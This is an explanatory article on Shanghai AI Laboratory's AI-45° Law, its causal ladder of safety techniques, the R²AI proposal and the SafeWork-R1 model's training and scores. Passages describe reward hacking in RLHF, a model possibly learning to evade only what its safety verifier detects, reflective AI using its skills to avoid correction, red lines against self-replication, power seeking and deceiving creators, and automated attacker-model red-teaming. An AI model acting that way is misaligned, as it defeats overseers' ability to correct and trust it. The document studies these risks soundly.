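# The AI-45° Law: Shanghai AI Laboratory's principle that safety and capability should advance together

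## What the principle says and where it came from

The AI-45° Law is the principle that, over the long run, the safety of AI systems should rise in step with their capability. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, put it forward in July 2024. The name comes from a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, where development follows a 45-degree line if the two grow together. The laboratory uses "safety" broadly, to include trustworthiness and agreement with human values. Zhou thinks development is now well below the 45-degree line because capability has advanced faster than safety.

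Zhou first set out the principle in a speech in Shanghai on 4 July 2024. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), published that December with Zhou as last author, discusses it at greater length. Most writing about the principle since then has come from the laboratory or Chinese media reports.

### The laboratory and its director

China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory* reproduces the laboratory's description of itself as "a national-level new-type research institute" launched at the World AI Conference in July 2020. In its *Profile* of the laboratory, MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, counts it among the state-backed institutes at the front of Chinese AI development, a position that big technology companies hold in the United States. The laboratory both builds general-purpose models and tests models for safety, so a rule about capability and safety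 applies to its own work. A demand to stop building models would also have applied to Zhou's staff.

Zhou came to the post from industry. According to Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, he spent fourteen years at IBM, where he became chief scientist of the Watson Group, then four at the Chinese retailer JD.com, where he ran the cloud and AI business. He founded the company Frontis.ai in 2021. His best-known research, according to TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*, is on how neural networks represent and summarise text. Tsinghua lists him as the laboratory's director from April 2024, while MERICS dates his appointment to July. Either way, he was new to the job when he gave the speech, which MERICS calls his inaugural one.

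### The speech of July 2024

Zhou spoke at the plenary session of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Premier Li Qiang had addressed the opening ceremony and spoken of the challenges AI raises for law, security, employment and ethics, Xinhua Silk Road reported. A Shanghai newspaper covered Zhou's speech the same day in *以共商促共享 以善治促善智* (郜, 叶 and colleagues, 2024). The headline is the conference slogan, which the organisers translate as "Governing AI for Good and for All".

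Zhou began by listing the public's worries about AI: leaked data and breaches of privacy and copyright, forgery and disinformation, bias, jobs, and, at the extreme, the loss of human control familiar from science fiction films. He thought these risks had begun to appear but were still mostly latent. He also cited the open letter of May 2023, in which hundreds of scientists and public figures ranked the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

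He argued that all this stems from AI developing out of balance, and showed the chart. On the horizontal axis, capability was growing exponentially. On the vertical axis were the usual safety techniques: red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), safety labels, guardrails and evaluations. He described these as scattered and fragmented, and said they come too late because developers add them after the fact. He called the resulting development 跛脚, or lame in one leg. Yang and colleagues' paper uses a harsher English term, "crippled AI".

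Zhou attributed safety's lag to unequal investment. He found safety research far behind capability research in how systematic it is, how much talent it attracts, how strong the commercial pull is and how much computing power it gets. 郜 and colleagues report no figures for any of these. Few people in 2024 would have disputed that safety lagged, but judging how far below the 45° line AI stands requires knowing the size of the gap. MERICS took the investment point as the core of the speech, summarising it as a call to shift spending towards safety research and technical measures. According to MERICS, Zhou also compared artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do) to nuclear fusion and argued that safety is a global public good.

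Zhou wanted a body of technology that puts safety first and still lets performance grow over the long term, which he called the AI-45° 平衡律, or "balance law". Over the long run, development should keep roughly to the 45-degree line. Short-term fluctuation is acceptable, but staying below or above the line for long is not. To keep to the line, he called for a strong push on technology, improvement across the whole process of building a model, the involvement of many parties, and agile governance. He said several technical routes might lead there, and his laboratory had started to explore one, a three-stage ladder built around causal reasoning.

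The ban on staying above the line is unusual. Many people have said that safety lags behind capability, but far fewer add that safety must not get too far ahead. Zhou said this would hold back development and the use of AI in industry. The Chinese report gives that reason directly after the words about staying above the line. The conference organisers' English press release, Barchart's *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024* (2024), applies it to both sides, so that too little safety also hurts industry. The organisers also loosened the rule a little by saying that AI should not remain "significantly" below or above 45 degrees for extended periods. A year later, Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) repeated the rule in nearly the same terms, again with one reason for both sides, but without "significantly".

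This ceiling is in some tension with the call to put safety first. If safety had priority, a surplus of it would be acceptable, or at worst wasteful. One way to reconcile the two is to read "first" as describing the order of work, so that engineers settle safety before they push performance, while the ceiling applies to where the field as a whole ends up. That reading is charitable, and the reports of the speech don't attribute it to Zhou. Whether a surplus of safety is a fault at all remains one of the main disputes about the principle.

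### What kind of law it is

Yang and colleagues wrote a position paper, which reports no experiments. They wrote that the field already had many proposals for assuring safety and many warnings of extreme risk, but no comprehensive guidelines for balancing safety against capability. They offered the AI-45° Law as "a guiding principle" to fill that gap. In his speech, Zhou had talked about where AI stands in relation to a line. Yang and colleagues instead worded the principle in terms of speed, so that capability and safety should improve at the same rate, with some deviation allowed.

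The AI-45° Law is a norm, a statement of how AI development ought to go, and it makes no predictions. The word "law" can mislead because AI research also has scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to measurements. A scaling law predicts roughly how far a model's prediction error will fall if a developer trains a larger model on more data with more computing power, and new measurements can show it to be wrong. As a description of how AI develops, the AI-45° Law would be false by Zhou's own account, since his complaint in July 2024 was that AI was nowhere near the line. Evidence bears on the norm only indirectly, by showing whether developers can follow it and what happens when they do or don't.

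A Chinese audience can read "balance law" as a rule of conduct more easily than the English name suggests, because the character 律 appears in both the word for a law of physics (定律) and the word for a religious precept (戒律). Zhou's own list of publications describes the law in Yang and colleagues' paper as being "for balancing capability with safety". It is not a legal requirement, and no regulator enforces it.

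### The red line and the yellow line

The rule tolerates short-term fluctuation, so Yang and colleagues added two further lines to limit how bad the fluctuation may get.

The red line marks the boundary beyond which harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, and no system may cross it. For its content they turned to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. At the meeting in Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on five dangers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* has the details:

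- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not have the power to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and help to carry it out. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well as making an exact copy.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
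- **Cyberattacks and deception.** These are the remaining two. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes them as systems that enable cyberattacks and systems that deceive their creators.

The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and meant to add to it at later meetings.

The yellow line is an early-warning threshold that shows a system is nearing dangerous capability while there is still time to act. On the chart, both lines belong below the diagonal, towards the lower right, where capability is high and safety has not kept up. A system drifting that way reaches the yellow line first.

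The diagonal only compares safety with capability, and the two lines add what that comparison leaves out. A weak chatbot with no safeguards sits below the diagonal but can't help anybody build a weapon, while a far more capable model might sit just as far below it and be a serious danger. The red line is about particular things that must not happen, however safety compares with capability.

Yang and colleagues' yellow line draws on the next IDAIS meeting, held in Venice in September 2024. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, lists Shanghai AI Laboratory among the participants and signatories. The Venice signatories wanted developers of the most advanced systems to show their own governments, through evaluations and other means, that they were not crossing red lines.

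Yang and colleagues also present the yellow line as a complement and extension to responsible scaling policies. Under these policies, which the American developer Anthropic introduced in 2023, a company names certain capabilities in advance and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Similarly, basic testing is enough below the yellow line, and a system beyond it needs stricter assurance. On Zhou's chart, a responsible scaling policy would look like a staircase, flat while a model stays within one level of capability and rising sharply at the next. The 45-degree line rises steadily, so safety has to improve a little with every gain in capability, including gains far too small to trigger anything in a company's policy. However, a responsible scaling policy is much easier to check, because the company has written down its thresholds.

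### Levels and rates

"Keep to the line" and "improve at the same rate" are the same instruction for a system already on the line, but they can differ for a system below it, which is where Zhou says AI is now. To illustrate, suppose that capability and safety can both be measured on a single scale of points, a large assumption that critics have reason to question. A system that starts with a capability of 80 and a safety of 50 is then 30 points below the line.

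| Rule for the next step | Capability | Safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 10 points | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Both gain 10 percent | 88 | 55 | 33 |
| Capability gains 10 points and safety returns to the line | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Capability waits and safety returns to the line | 80 | 80 | 0 |

*The numbers are illustrative and measure no real system.*

If safety starts 30 points behind capability and both gain the same number of points, the system moves at 45 degrees, as the name suggests, but parallel to the line, so safety stays 30 points behind. If both instead grow by 10 percent each round, the ratio of safety to capability stays the same, but the gap widens to about 78 points after ten rounds. Growing by 10 percent each is an ordinary meaning of "the same rate", so a developer could follow that wording exactly and still end up further from the line every round.

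Getting back to the line is far more demanding. If capability gains 10 points, safety has to gain 40, four times as much. If capability stays at 80, safety has to gain 30. So the rule does not specify whether a lagging developer should speed up safety work or slow down everything else. In the speech, Zhou proposed more investment and better technology, and did not suggest that developers should wait.

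The texts fairly clearly favour a return to the line. Zhou's rule forbids staying below 45 degrees for long, and AI that is already below the line would stay there forever if safety and capability made equal gains. Yang and colleagues call today's AI crippled, so it would make little sense for them to accept its staying a constant distance from the line. "The same rate" is best read as applying once AI has reached the line, with safety growing faster than capability until then. This would be hard if capability grows exponentially, as Zhou describes, because safety would have to grow exponentially too just to keep up.

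The principle has no timetable. None of the reports of the speech quotes Zhou defining "long", and the paper doesn't quantify "some deviation", so a developer who has been below the line for three years can still call it a fluctuation.

### From tug of war to mountain climb

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Zhou told interviewers that people used to think of development and safety as a tug of war, but he now preferred to compare them to climbing a mountain. *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (范 and 江, 2026) reports that this was the first time he had proposed the comparison. He said climbers have to make sure their footing is safe with each step up, and must neither ignore the risks to reach the summit nor stand still for the sake of safety.

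In the same interview, Zhou praised the Chinese leadership for consistently following its strategy of "coordinating development and security". Chinese has one word, 安全, for both safety and security, and Zhou uses it for the vertical axis of his chart. The 45-degree line seems to reflect the official strategy, since it treats too little safety and too much as equally undesirable, although Zhou does not say that he based the line on that strategy.

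The climbing comparison keeps both halves of the 2024 rule. Safety helps capability advance, as good footing helps a climber get higher, whereas in a tug of war one side gains only what the other loses. The new version is stricter in one respect, because a climber who checks every foothold can't let safety dip for a while, which Zhou allowed in 2024 as long as it recovered.

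## The Causal Ladder and the idea of built-in safety

The AI-45° Law sets a direction for AI development but doesn't include a method for following it. In his July 2024 speech, Zhou offered one method, the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI, which is the laboratory's ranking of safety techniques. He named it in tribute to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose "ladder of causation" ranks questions about cause and effect.

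### Pearl's three rungs

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) uses aspirin as one of its examples, which can illustrate every level of the ladder.

The lowest rung, association, covers which things tend to occur together. Suppose a survey records who took aspirin this afternoon and who has a headache this evening. It shows how common headaches are among people who took aspirin, written P(headache | aspirin) in Pearl's notation.

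The next rung, intervention, covers what happens if somebody acts. If you take an aspirin, will your headache go? Pearl writes this as P(headache | do(aspirin)), where "do" means that someone sets the value instead of observing it. You can answer this question with a randomised trial but not with the survey. People with bad headaches are more likely to take aspirin, so those who took it might report more pain than those who didn't, even if the pills work.

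Counterfactuals, at the top of the ladder, concern what would have happened in a particular case. If you took an aspirin and your headache went, a counterfactual question is whether it would have gone without it. Even a trial can't settle this, because nobody can repeat the same evening without the pill. Pearl argues that an answer requires a model of how the causes work.

Someone who can answer questions on a high rung can also answer those below it, but no amount of data from a lower rung is enough on its own to answer questions on a higher one. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) describes the formal result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which shows that two causal models can agree on everything at one rung and still disagree on higher ones.

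### The laboratory's three layers

Yang and colleagues matched one layer of safety techniques to each rung.

The **approximate alignment layer** corresponds to association. It is meant to align a model broadly with human values, so that it understands instructions and makes fewer biased or unethical choices. One method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on questions paired with good answers. Another is machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data, such as private information or errors. But models generalise poorly from such examples, so their values can be distorted in situations the training did not cover. According to 郜 and colleagues, Zhou thought in 2024 that the field was still mostly at this stage and had only partly begun the next.

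The **intervenable layer** corresponds to intervention. Its aim is that people can trace and check each step of a model's reasoning, and correct it in real time. Yang and colleagues list several methods here, including:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training;
- mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers alter a model's internal features and watch how its behaviour changes;
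- controllable generation, which holds a model's output to set requirements, such as a given style or the absence of abuse.

None of these quite achieves the aim. RLHF changes a model during training but does not let an operator correct its reasoning as it happens. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that most models are too opaque for outside intervention, and they think fixing this requires rethinking how models reason at the architectural level.

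The **reflectable layer** corresponds to counterfactuals. A system at this layer should examine its own decisions as it reasons and catch errors before they accumulate. A world model, which represents how the system's actions affect its surroundings, would let it estimate what a different choice would have led to. "Value reflection" means deliberating about which values are worth pursuing, and counterfactual interpretability means tracing which causes produced a decision. Yang and colleagues also want several models to check one another. In 2024 this layer was mostly an aspiration, since they judged that models at the time often lacked genuine self-reflection. The laboratory's later model SafeWork-R1 attempts to implement it.

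In the diagram of the ladder, safety specifications are "hand-written" on the bottom layer, "interactive" on the middle one and "autonomous" at the top. If "autonomous" means that the system writes its own safety rules, the top layer removes some of the human control that the middle layer is supposed to provide.

### Five levels of trustworthiness

Yang and colleagues also defined five levels of trustworthy AGI, each building on the one before: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. They mapped these levels against the three layers in a matrix. Trustworthy perception doesn't depend on the reflectable layer, trustworthy reasoning depends on it a little, and the dependence increases at higher levels.

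They then placed the models of 2024 on the matrix. They associated the Llama, Qwen and InternLM families with approximate alignment because these models were trained on filtered text and then fine-tuned. Further training with human feedback added techniques from the intervenable layer. The matrix also included GPT-4 and a preview of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The placements are based on training methods and don't measure how safely the models behave.

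### Does the analogy with Pearl hold?

RLHF is the hardest case for the analogy. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes the standard procedure. Annotators choose the better of two answers, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. The language model then produces new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

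That last step can reasonably be placed on the intervention rung, because the model tries things and learns from the result. Pearl says AI planners gain interventional knowledge by exercising their available actions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts multi-armed bandits, a simple kind of trial-and-error learning, on that rung too.

However, the model learns how its answers affect a score, and the score comes from a reward model that has only learned which features of an answer tend to go with approval. According to *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these features include length, bullet points and a confident tone. A language model can raise its score by producing more of them without producing answers that people prefer, a failure known as reward hacking. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*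 (2026) describes a similar problem and proposes a reward model that filters such features out.

Standard RLHF involves intervention with respect to the reward model, but mostly association with respect to the people whose values it is supposed to capture. The data is still partly experimental, because developers choose which answers annotators see. It can show that people prefer one answer to another, but usually not why, because a longer answer, for example, often differs in other ways as well. By Pearl's criterion, a system that only optimises some property of observed data stays on the bottom rung, however sophisticated the objective.

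The laboratory has changed where it places human-preference alignment. Zhou's speech put it in the first stage. Five months later, Yang and colleagues put RLHF on the second layer, and by September 2025 another paper from the laboratory had moved RLHF back to the first level.

A deeper problem is that Pearl's rungs classify what a reasoner can work out, while the laboratory's layers often classify what people do to a model. Mechanistic interpretability involves intervention in Pearl's sense, but it gives causal knowledge to the researcher and perhaps none to the model. The laboratory puts unlearning on the bottom layer, although the natural test of its success is counterfactual, namely whether the model behaves as it would if it had never seen the data.

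The higher layers also don't guarantee the lower ones, as the rungs of Pearl's ladder do. Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the simpler ones. But a system that reflects on its values won't necessarily accept correction, and if it is good at imagining alternatives, it might use that skill to avoid being corrected. Developers would therefore have to secure each layer separately.

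It is also unclear whether climbing the ladder moves a system towards the 45-degree line. Zhou said that real balance requires completing the second stage and attempting the third, but Yang and colleagues call the ladder a "taxonomy" and ran no experiments to test this. Some of its techniques raise capability as well as safety. A world model that predicts the consequences of actions, for example, would make a system better at planning, whatever it is planning. If capability rose more than safety, the system would end up further below the line despite climbing the ladder. Testing this would require comparing models of similar capability trained with techniques from different layers. Until researchers do that, the ladder is best treated as a way of sorting techniques and a hypothesis about which ones matter most.

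### From "Make AI Safe" to "Make Safe AI"

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), again with Zhou as last author, took the idea further in *R²AI*. They presented the work at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, under the title *Position: Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*.

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory divide safety research into two approaches. "Make AI Safe" means developing a model first and then adding safety through alignment training, red-teaming and guardrails. They consider this expensive, brittle and always late in responding to new threats. "Make Safe AI" means designing safety in from the start, for example through mathematical guarantees. They prefer this approach but think existing versions struggle in an open world, where designers can't foresee every risk. In their own version, "safe-by-coevolution", a system keeps learning safety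 as its capability grows.

The model for this is the immune system. Sun and colleagues want AI to have the two properties that give R²AI its name: resistance, the capacity to withstand known threats, and resilience, the capacity to recover from unforeseen ones and improve. They acknowledge one large difference from biology. Living systems can tolerate individual failures, but a single catastrophic failure of an advanced AI could be irreversible.

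*Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025) also criticises static testing and argues for using present uncertainties to prepare for worse ones.

Sun and colleagues replaced the five trustworthiness levels with five levels of "Make Safe AI". In their slides for ICML, they map these onto the original ladder.

| Level | How it is meant to provide safety | Layer of the 2024 ladder |
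|---|---|---|
| L1 Alignment | Fine-tuning, RLHF and similar training | Approximate alignment |
| L2 Intervention | Monitoring the system and stopping it when it crosses a threshold | Intervenable |
| L3 Mimetic reflection | Reasoning about risks by imitating proven safe behaviour | Reflectable |
| L4 Evolutionary reflection | Safety mechanisms that adapt along with capability and surroundings | Reflectable |
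| L5 Verifiable reflection | Mathematical proof that the safety guarantees hold | Reflectable |

The first two levels supply resistance and the other three resilience.

In one of their more contentious proposals, Sun and colleagues would let AI systems form their own goals under continual safety supervision. They think stable, safe goals would help a system behave consistently in new situations. They also cite the hypothesis that danger is most acute when a system combines intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals of its own. Some researchers conclude from this that developers should withhold the goals and build AI as a tool. Sun and colleagues would deliberately add the goals and rely on supervision to contain the danger, though they accept that the goals may drift.

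### Fast models, slow models and a wind tunnel

Suppose someone sends an R²AI system a harmful request disguised as a chemistry exercise. A small "fast safe model" screens it first, using rules and specialised detectors. If the fast model can't judge the request, it goes to the "slow safe model", a large general model that reasons about the risk and writes the answer. The fast model checks the answer before releasing it. Sun and colleagues borrow this division from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of quick, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

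The "safety wind tunnel" tests this pair with an attacker model that generates harmful requests and a verifier that checks whether the responses break the safety rules. Developers use the recorded failures for training. The fast model gets quick patches for specific attacks, while the slow model learns more general lessons through reinforcement learning. New attacks from real users go back into the tunnel, and the attacker gets harder to beat as the defences improve.

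Many of these parts are familiar. The fast model is a guardrail and the wind tunnel is automated red-teaming, both of which Sun and colleagues associate with "Make AI Safe". They say their red-teaming differs because it runs continuously and feeds back into the system, while ordinary red-teaming looks for failures at fixed points in time. This would change how developers work, though perhaps by less than the two slogans suggest.

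*R²AI* contains no experiment. Sun and colleagues didn't build the full system or compare it with ordinary safety training, and their conference slides show no results either. The only data in the paper are scores of existing models on a chart of capability against safety.

### The induction argument

Sun and colleagues do offer a formal argument that safety could last. They write A_t for the system at step t of its development and M for the "safety margin", the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe. The argument has three steps:

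1. At some time t₀ there is a system that meets the conditions, so A_t₀ ∈ M.
2. Whenever a system meets them, a coevolutionary process C produces a successor that also does. If A_t ∈ M, then A_t+1 = C(A_t) ∈ M.
3. By induction, every later system meets them too, so A_t ∈ M for all t ≥ t₀.

The logic is valid, just as a whole row of dominoes falls if the first one falls and each knocks over the next. The difficulty is all in the first two steps, which Sun and colleagues label as hypotheses and don't prove.

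The starting guarantee is already demanding. Sun and colleagues expect to obtain it by combining formal verification, human oversight and existing alignment techniques. But they place mathematical proof of safety at L5, the top level of their own scale, and describe existing alignment as static and based on correlation. If the guarantee requires proof, their argument starts by assuming something close to the final achievement, while if ordinary testing is enough, the first system is only probably safe.

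The second hypothesis has to hold at every upgrade, so small risks of failure add up. If each upgrade independently has a 99 percent chance of preserving safety, the chance of getting through 100 upgrades without a failure is about 37 percent. Raising that chance to 99 percent would require a failure rate of about one in 10,000 per upgrade. A verifier would have to be extremely good to establish such a low rate, but Sun and colleagues allow it to be a classifier trained on known failures, which is poorly suited to catching new kinds.

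The formula also leaves out capability. A process C that changed nothing would satisfy the second hypothesis, since a safe system would stay safe. So even if both hypotheses are true, they show only that the system stays safe, not that safety and capability rise together along a 45-degree line.

Sun and colleagues expect the process to break down sometimes, so they add a "reset-and-recover" rule. If a system shows red-line behaviour or meets a risk outside its safety margin, developers halt it, redefine the margin and use trusted earlier versions to build a new checkpoint that they can verify. The induction then restarts from that checkpoint.

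This is a sensible engineering precaution, but it weakens the formal guarantee. If developers have to redefine M after a surprise, a system could satisfy the old M and still be dangerous. The rule also works only if they detect the problem while they can still stop it. They have that chance when a failure happens inside the wind tunnel, but once a deployed system has caused irreversible harm, restoring an earlier version of the model would not undo the damage.

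## SafeWork: training and testing models under the principle

*R²AI* is only a proposal, but the laboratory has also trained and tested models under the AI-45° Law, in a line of work it calls SafeWork. SafeWork-R1 is a model, SafeWork-T1 is a software platform for training such models, and SafeWork-F is a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. AI45Lab, a safety group inside the laboratory that took its name from the law, describes its mission as "to co-evolve the safety and capability of AI" and its technical vision as "Make Safe AI". AI45Lab's *Updates* also lists DeepSight, which pairs a toolkit for testing a model's safety with one for diagnosing what went wrong.

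SafeWork-R1, released in July 2025, is the laboratory's main attempt to show that a model can follow the 45-degree line. Its developers made it by further training Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that takes both text and pictures. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the technical report that describes the process, lists Zhou as scientific director.

### Three verifiers

Most of the extra training was reinforcement learning, which depends on scoring the model's answers. Simple rules work for scoring maths answers but not for judging whether advice is dangerous, so the laboratory trained three other models, called verifiers, to do the scoring.

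The **safety verifier** was trained on answers that people had sorted into six classes, including "unsafe", "safe with warning" and "unnecessary refusal". The last class matters because a verifier that checked only for harm would teach a model to refuse everything. On the laboratory's own test set, the verifier judged about 86 percent of answers correctly, compared with 78 percent for GPT-4.1, the best of the other models.

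The **value verifier** labels an answer good or bad and can explain why. Its training data covered more than 70 kinds of moral situation, which the laboratory drew up with experts from the humanities and social sciences. An answer to a malicious request counted as good only if it also steered the conversation in a constructive direction.

The **knowledge verifier** penalises lucky guesses. Its developers sampled several answers to each question and treated the model as uncertain if the answers disagreed. They then used correct but uncertain answers as bad examples, alongside the wrong ones.

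### SafeLadder's four stages

The laboratory calls the whole training method SafeLadder. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of long, step-by-step reasoning. Many of these came from stronger models, and the developers filtered out wrong or repetitive examples.

The second stage is joint reinforcement learning on safety, values, knowledge and general ability. Each answer gets a reward with four parts:

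R = w₁R_visual + w₂R_helpful + w₃R_format + w₄R_task

The visual part rewards attention to the important things in a picture. The helpful part rewards useful answers to harmless requests and caution with risky ones. The format part makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The task part covers safety, ethics, factual accuracy and following instructions. The developers gave the parts similar weights so that none would dominate.

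A weighted sum lets a gain in one part make up for a loss in another. With equal weights, an answer that loses 0.2 on the task part for being less safe but gains 0.3 on the helpful part still scores higher overall. This is a reasonable way to make a model better on average, but it doesn't work like a red line, which a model shouldn't cross however helpful the answer would be.

The developers raised the model's general capability before they began joint training on safety, values and capability. They had noticed that models tend to become less safe when they are later trained on harder reasoning tasks, so they left safety until after general capability. They also thought a more capable model would understand instructions better and avoid unsafe answers in complicated situations. Both reasons are plausible, but they put safety second in the order of training, though not necessarily in priority.

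The third stage teaches the model to reason more briefly. The laboratory had found that a reasoning model's written thoughts are often less safe than its final answer, so a model might discuss dangerous details at length before declining to help. For general problems, the developers sorted the model's sampled answers by length, then slightly raised the rewards for the shorter half and slightly lowered them for the longer half. For example, a long answer with a reward of 1 lost 0.025. They found that this improved efficiency as well as scores on safety and value tests.

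In the last stage, the model learns to search for information and to state how confident it is. Accuracy and reliability can conflict here, because training a model only to be right more often can make it overconfident. The developers set a reliability target of 0.9 and adjusted the weight on reliability, λ, after each step:

λ_new = λ_old × exp(β(0.9 − U))

U is the model's current reliability and β controls the size of the adjustment. If U is below 0.9, the exponent is positive and reliability gets more weight in the next step. Once U passes 0.9, the weight shrinks again. This is the part of SafeLadder that most resembles the AI-45° Law, since whatever lags gets more emphasis until it catches up, although the developers applied it to confidence rather than harm.

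It seems to have worked well. Across four search tests, average accuracy rose from 26 percent for the base model to 43 percent, while the share of confidently wrong answers fell from 43 percent to 8 percent. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49 percent, but was confidently wrong 46 percent of the time.

### Results on safety and general tests

The table gives the main scores, in percent. Higher is better on every row.

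| Test | What it covers | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests involving pictures | 70.4 | 92.0 | 78.2 |
| MSSBench | Requests whose safety depends on the picture | 53.8 | 74.8 | 69.1 |
| XSTest-Safe | Harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse | 91.2 | 99.2 | 96.4 |
| SIUO | Harmless inputs that can lead to an unsafe answer | 38.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 |
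| **Average of these four** | | **63.4** | **89.2** | **84.1** |
| FLAMES | Human values, under hostile questioning in Chinese | 39.1 | 65.3 | 33.3 |
| M³oralBench, response | Moral responses to pictures | 75.7 | 70.9 | 61.7 |
| Average of five general tests | Reasoning, mathematics and exams | 61.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 | not given |

The laboratory illustrates the behavior it wants with an example from MSSBench, in which a user sends a picture of someone snowboarding in a city and asks how to improve balance and control. SafeWork-R1 gives the usual tips, then warns that snowboarding in a city is risky and advises the user to check that the place is safe and legal. Refusing the request would make no sense because it is harmless, but the picture shows a danger that the text doesn't mention.

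The safety gains are large, and they did not come from refusing more, because the model's score on XSTest-Safe also rose. SIUO accounts for about half of the rise in the four-test average. The model also improved on all five general capability tests in the main comparison, and half of that gain came from Olympiad problems.

Two scores fell. The moral-response score dropped by 4.8 points, although the model improved on the other two parts of M³oralBench. IFEval, which tests instruction following, dropped by 11.4 points. The laboratory describes this as "no significant drop", which is hard to accept because it is larger than the 7.7-point average gain on the five general tests, and following instructions is a fairly basic capability for an assistant.

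The laboratory's headline figures are average improvements of 46.54 percent on safety tests and 13.45 percent on seven general tests. These are relative gains, not percentage points. The average score on the four safety tests rose by only 25.8 points, while the relative gains across the safety and value tests average about 48 percent, close to the headline figure. The seven general tests could have gained an average of 13.45 points only if MM-IFEval, the one missing from the table, had risen by about 67 points. Relative gains make improvements from low scores look especially large. For example, SIUO's rise from 38.2 to 90.5 is a gain of 137 percent.

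In a web summary of *SafeWork-R1*, Wang (2025), one of the project's core leads, concludes that safety and capability need not trade off if the base model is strong enough and the training is well designed. The results support a weaker claim, that one round of training can raise most scores for both safety and capability. They don't show whether the safety training reduced capability, because none of the tables includes a copy of Qwen that received the same general training but no safety training. If such a copy scored 72 on the general tests, the safety training would have lowered capability by about three points, even though SafeWork-R1 still beat its base model.

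### Where the scores fall on the chart

The laboratory also drew its own version of Zhou's chart. Each point shows the safety and capability scores of SafeWork-R1 at one stage of training. Both scores rise as training proceeds, and the laboratory presents this as "achieving the AI-45° Law".

Anyone can make a rough chart of the same kind from the final scores, using the four-test safety average and the five-test general average.

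| Model | Safety | General | Safety minus general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.6 | 84.2 | −2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 75.3 | 72.6 | +2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.1 | 64.6 | +19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 49.3 | +19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.4 | 61.2 | +2.2 |
| SafeWork-R1 | 89.2 | 68.9 | +20.3 |

Taken literally, these numbers fit the principle poorly. Qwen was already almost on the 45-degree line, and SafeLadder moved it at an angle of about 73 degrees into the region above the line, where Zhou said AI should not stay for long. None of the models is far below the line, although Zhou's complaint was that AI is far below it.

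The numbers shouldn't be taken literally. A point on a safety test and a point on an Olympiad test have no common unit, and a harder set of safety tests would move every model down the chart. The laboratory's plot has the same problem. It can show that both scores rose during training, but whether they rose at 45 degrees depends on which tests the laboratory chose and how it scaled them.

### How independent the tests were

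The laboratory built the model, trained the verifiers and ran the tests. It also designed the safety verifier's training data around risk categories consistent with the evaluation benchmarks. SafeWork-R1 was therefore trained on the kinds of risk that the tests cover, and its competitors may not have been, though this doesn't mean that the test questions leaked into training. A fairer test would use types of harm that the developers had not planned for.

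In the attack tests, the laboratory tried to trick several models into giving harmful answers, and SafeWork-R1 resisted about as well as the best of them, or better. These tests have a more direct problem, because the laboratory's own safety verifier judged the answers, and it had also helped to train SafeWork-R1. Training may have taught the model to avoid only the harms that the verifier detects. The developers found some sign of this when they read a sample of the conversations themselves and saw that the verifier had not given high harm scores to some answers that contained harmful content.

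The laboratory also recruited 243 people, 237 of whom provided usable data, to talk with SafeWork-R1 and four other models in random order. It concluded that SafeWork-R1 was comparable to the leading models and better in some respects. Human judgement is a useful check on automatic scores, but the conversation topics came from SIUO and M³oralBench, so this was not really a new test. The laboratory also reported that SafeWork-R1 never deceived users, based on software that analyses the language of its replies. Such software can detect a manipulative style, but it would find a false statement in a calm and formal style much harder to catch.

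There is better evidence that the method works on other models. The laboratory applied SafeLadder, or parts of it, to a smaller Qwen model, to InternVL3-78B and to a text-only DeepSeek model, and most safety scores rose sharply. Capability mostly stayed about the same or improved. The DeepSeek version lost about one point on each of two reasoning tests but gained seven to nine points on three others.

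The developers also looked for signs that safety had become part of how the model thinks. They measured how much information its internal state carried about a safe answer, and found sudden peaks, which they call "safety aha moments", at words such as "avoid" and "remember". On Pearl's ladder, this finding is an association. The peaks may help to cause the safe answer, or the model may produce such words once it is already heading towards one.

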